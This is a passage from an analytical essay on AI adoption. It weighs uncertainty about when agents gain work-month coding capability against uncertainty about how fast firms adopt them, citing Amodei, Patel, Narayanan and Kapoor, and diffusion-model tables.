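Narayanan and Kapoor treat programming as an especially good test because it has few regulatory barriers and still hasn't had mass layoffs caused by AI. The absence of mass layoffs is good evidence that they don't follow automatically once agents can write most of the code, but weaker evidence that organisations are the bottleneck, because agents still fail at much of the work. In October, agents completed less than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

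Some firms have cut staff before the capability arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. They present this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. The result also means that AI can affect jobs before firms adopt it, which a forecast can't represent if it only adds a lag to the date the capability arrives.

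### Is slow uptake a sign of missing capability?

Patel (2025), the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people use slow diffusion as a comforting excuse for capabilities the models lack. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is a gamble on someone they barely know. An AI as able as a person would be easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could run more copies of one that had proved itself. Firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for such an AI. They pay far less, so Patel concludes that today's models must lack something important.

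Patel thinks AI models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. A company could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs contain hundreds of small tasks like this. Training a model for each task would cost more than it saved.

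The revenue argument is rough but fairly convincing for office work in general. Patel put the gap between AI companies' revenue and knowledge workers' earnings at four orders of magnitude. It was nearer three, because OpenAI and Anthropic together earned roughly $30 billion a year at the time and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Revenue also understates use if AI is cheap. An agent that does $600 of work for $100 brings in only a sixth of the wage, but a sixfold difference in price can't explain a thousandfold gap.

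Patel makes an exception for coding. In the interview with Amodei, Patel suggested that this is because a codebase already records much of what a new programmer would have to learn on the job, and an agent can read it. If so, missing capability should account for less of the delay in adopting AI for coding than for other work, and organisational factors should account for more.

Amodei's reply used the same exception. Any developer can set up Claude Code easily, yet start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. A large company first has to satisfy its legal, security and compliance staff. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers how 3,000 developers will start using it. A large firm's older code may also be harder for agents, so capability could explain part of the delay, though not the weeks a contract spends in legal review.

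*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives another reason to focus on capability. Erdil expects most of the gains from AI to come from tasks it can't yet do at all, whereas economists often estimate its future effect from the tasks it can do now. Erdil describes one such estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which starts with the 20% of work exposed to language models, assumes that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, and ends with a gain in output of under 1% over ten years. This result depends on the list of tasks staying the same.

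This criticism applies less to forecasts of coding. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, which now include most of the work of writing code but not choosing what to build. OpenAI's researchers still mostly made those choices themselves in 2026. A forecast that assumes people will always make them could therefore be badly wrong, even if it correctly predicts the spread of today's agents.

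### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei gives a wider range for the lag between capability and revenue than for when the capability arrives. He describes capability as one fast exponential and its spread through the economy as another that depends on it. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In February 2026 he thought that models would be able to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years, and he had a hunch that AI would match what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" on a similar timescale. Revenue in the trillions might follow one or two years after that, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

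Anthropic's spending depends on both estimates. Building data centres takes a year or two, so early in 2026, with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, it had to decide how much computing power to buy for 2027. If revenue grew tenfold each year for another two years, it would reach $1 trillion, but if it grew fivefold each year, it would reach only $250 billion. In the slower case, a company that had committed to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year would owe four times its revenue. Amodei said that such a mistake would mean bankruptcy and that Anthropic had therefore bought less.

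A purchasing decision of this size is better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than a remark in an interview. But it isn't independent evidence that he is right, and Anthropic benefits if customers expect fast progress and investors expect careful spending. We also can't use Anthropic's past revenue growth to separate the two exponentials, because revenue reflects both.

### What the two sides agreed on in 2025

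At a workshop in July 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, Kapoor and an AI 2027 author spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini had first drafted. The two sides agreed that AI would act as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, industries would hand tasks to AI gradually, as they came to trust the systems and built the tools and procedures they needed.

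So even those who saw the arrival of capability as the larger uncertainty expected today's agents to spread gradually. The groups disagreed about what comes later. AI 2027 predicted that AI companies would automate research and then progress very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that building strong AGI would itself require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be built.

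They also agreed that AI might pass most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. So high scores in the next few years would not settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a perfect score on SWE-bench would mean that AI could replace software engineers. AI 2027 accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but considers the gap smaller.

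The two sides no longer agree on part of this. In November 2025 all the authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although for the AI 2027 side it was a close call. Their three medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two definitions are similar enough that the sides now probably disagree about the next two years as well as the next ten.

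### Which uncertainty is larger?

Which uncertainty is larger depends on how much adoption is being forecast. If firms can start giving agents larger projects once agents complete work-month tasks with 80% success, Malo and colleagues' two trend lines put that start in September 2028 and August 2030. The table models how fast adoption then spreads with the two illustrative Bass curves, one in which existing users influence others at the original strength and one in which that influence is twice as strong.

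| Share of eventual adopters | Gap due to arrival date | Gap due to speed of spread | Earliest to latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 years | 0.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |

The two gaps are equal at about 39% adoption. Below that level, the date capability arrives matters more, and above it the speed of spread does. A company that sells agents to start-ups should therefore worry mostly about the capability trend, while a government planning for economy-wide use should worry more about how fast agents spread.

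The 39% is sensitive to choices the forecaster has to make. The next table shows where the crossing point moves when one of these choices changes at a time.

| Change to the comparison | Gap due to arrival date | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | 39% |
| 50% success on work-month tasks is enough | 1.2 years | 22% |
| Firms need 80% success on work-year tasks | 2.6 years | 55% |
| The doubled quantity is adoption that happens regardless of others | 1.9 years | 68% |
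| 30% of eventual adopters start at once | 1.9 years | 73% |
| Horizons on real work may be up to 33 times shorter than on tests | 4.7 years | 89% |

Assuming that 30% start at once may be more realistic than starting from zero, as the basic Bass curve does, because many developers already have an agent and can get a better model as an update. Their early start removes the slow first years, when uncertainty about the spread would otherwise build up.

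The last row combines the uncertainty about METR's trend with Naam's estimate of the gap between tests and OpenAI's internal work. If the gap is real, agents need five more doublings, which would take almost three years on the slower trend. Some of Naam's factor probably comes from how companies time human work, so this row is an extreme case. It still shows that the capability's arrival date can be much less certain than two trend lines suggest.

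Other evidence reduces the uncertainty about the arrival date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This favours the trend that starts in 2023, which gives the earlier arrival date. Raising the probability of that date from 50% to 80% reduces the standard deviation of the arrival date by a fifth.

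The tables also leave out uncertainty about the ceiling, which is the share of firms that will eventually adopt. If that share could be all firms or only half, then 60% of firms might use agents for month-long tasks by the mid-2030s, or might never do so. For forecasts of very broad use, this uncertainty is therefore probably larger than either gap in the table, which supports the diffusion view.

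### If better models spread faster

The comparison so far treats arrival and spread as independent. The four possible combinations give these dates for 50% adoption.

| Arrival of the capability | Fast spread | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| September 2028 | November 2032 | April 2035 |
| August 2030 | October 2034 | March 2037 |

If better models also spread faster, an early arrival usually comes with a fast spread and a late arrival with a slow one. The likely dates are then November 2032 for the early, fast case and March 2037 for the late, slow one, and the capability trend explains most of this gap of more than four years. In the threshold example from the discussion of diffusion, where each firm adopts once agents are good enough for it, capability explains the whole gap.

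The speed of adoption also affects when new capabilities arrive, because AI companies pay for computing power partly from revenue. Slow adoption leaves them with less to spend on the next model. Amodei's cautious purchases of computing power for 2027 are an example. A forecaster who expects slow adoption should expect new capabilities to arrive somewhat later, unless investors make up the difference.

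A late arrival could also shorten the lag, because firms would have more time to prepare with weaker agents. Microsoft's .NET team wrote build instructions and changed its firewall for one agent, and later models can use the same setup. If this effect dominates, errors about arrival and spread largely cancel out, and the likely dates are April 2035 and October 2034, only six months apart.

Events since late 2025 suggest that the link between capability and spread is strong among people who already use AI and weak among those who don't. Claude Code and Codex gained users quickly after the models improved that winter, but the Census figure for the share of firms using AI rose by less than a percentage point in three months. Treating capability and spread as independent is therefore a fair first approximation when forecasting adoption across all firms, but a poor one for professional developers.

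### Observations that would separate the views

If capability is the main constraint, use should jump within weeks of a better model's release. Something like this happened in early 2026, when Codex's weekly users tripled and total use rose fivefold from the start of the year, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex*. The average user therefore did about 1.7 times as much. The report credits GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex as well as the launch of a new Codex product, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the models. A company could measure a new model's effect by giving it to randomly chosen customers a month early, with the same app at the same price. If those customers soon used the app much more than the others did, capability had been limiting their use.

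Differences between similar firms with the same model would support the view that the larger uncertainty is how fast capability spreads. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that firms in the top 10% for AI use produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. The typical firms could buy the same models, which suggests that lack of access wasn't what held them back.

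That comparison is weaker than it looks, however. OpenAI picks the top firms each month by how much they use AI, so they are ahead by definition, and the firms in that group may change between periods. They may also do more programming, in which case a better coding model would widen the gap even if all firms adapted equally well. A fair test would match firms by industry, size and type of software.

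Comparing departments avoids some of these problems. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. The multiples outside engineering are large partly because those departments started with very few users. All the departments had access to the same models, so engineers must have started earlier because agents suited their work better, because they were more willing to try agents, or both. If the other departments catch up during a period without major new models, slow diffusion was the main cause of their delay.

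A long pause in releases would give an even clearer result. If firms' use of the existing models kept growing for a year, it would mean that firms had not yet caught up with what the models could do. If growth stopped within a few months, it would mean that users had been waiting for better models or had run out of money.

Evidence from inside AI companies would test the timing view most directly. In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if he learned from AI companies' records that they were giving AI the authority of a team leader, letting it make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would change many of his views. Google's report and METR's study of Anthropic both describe AI with much less authority. Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that their whole thesis is more likely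 to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning it improves its successors with little human help.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast puts automated AI research in 2027, so this test may come soon. It would show whether AI companies can automate their own work without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan predicts that the effect elsewhere will be gradual whatever happens inside those companies. Measuring how long other firms take to change their use of agents afterwards would test that prediction.
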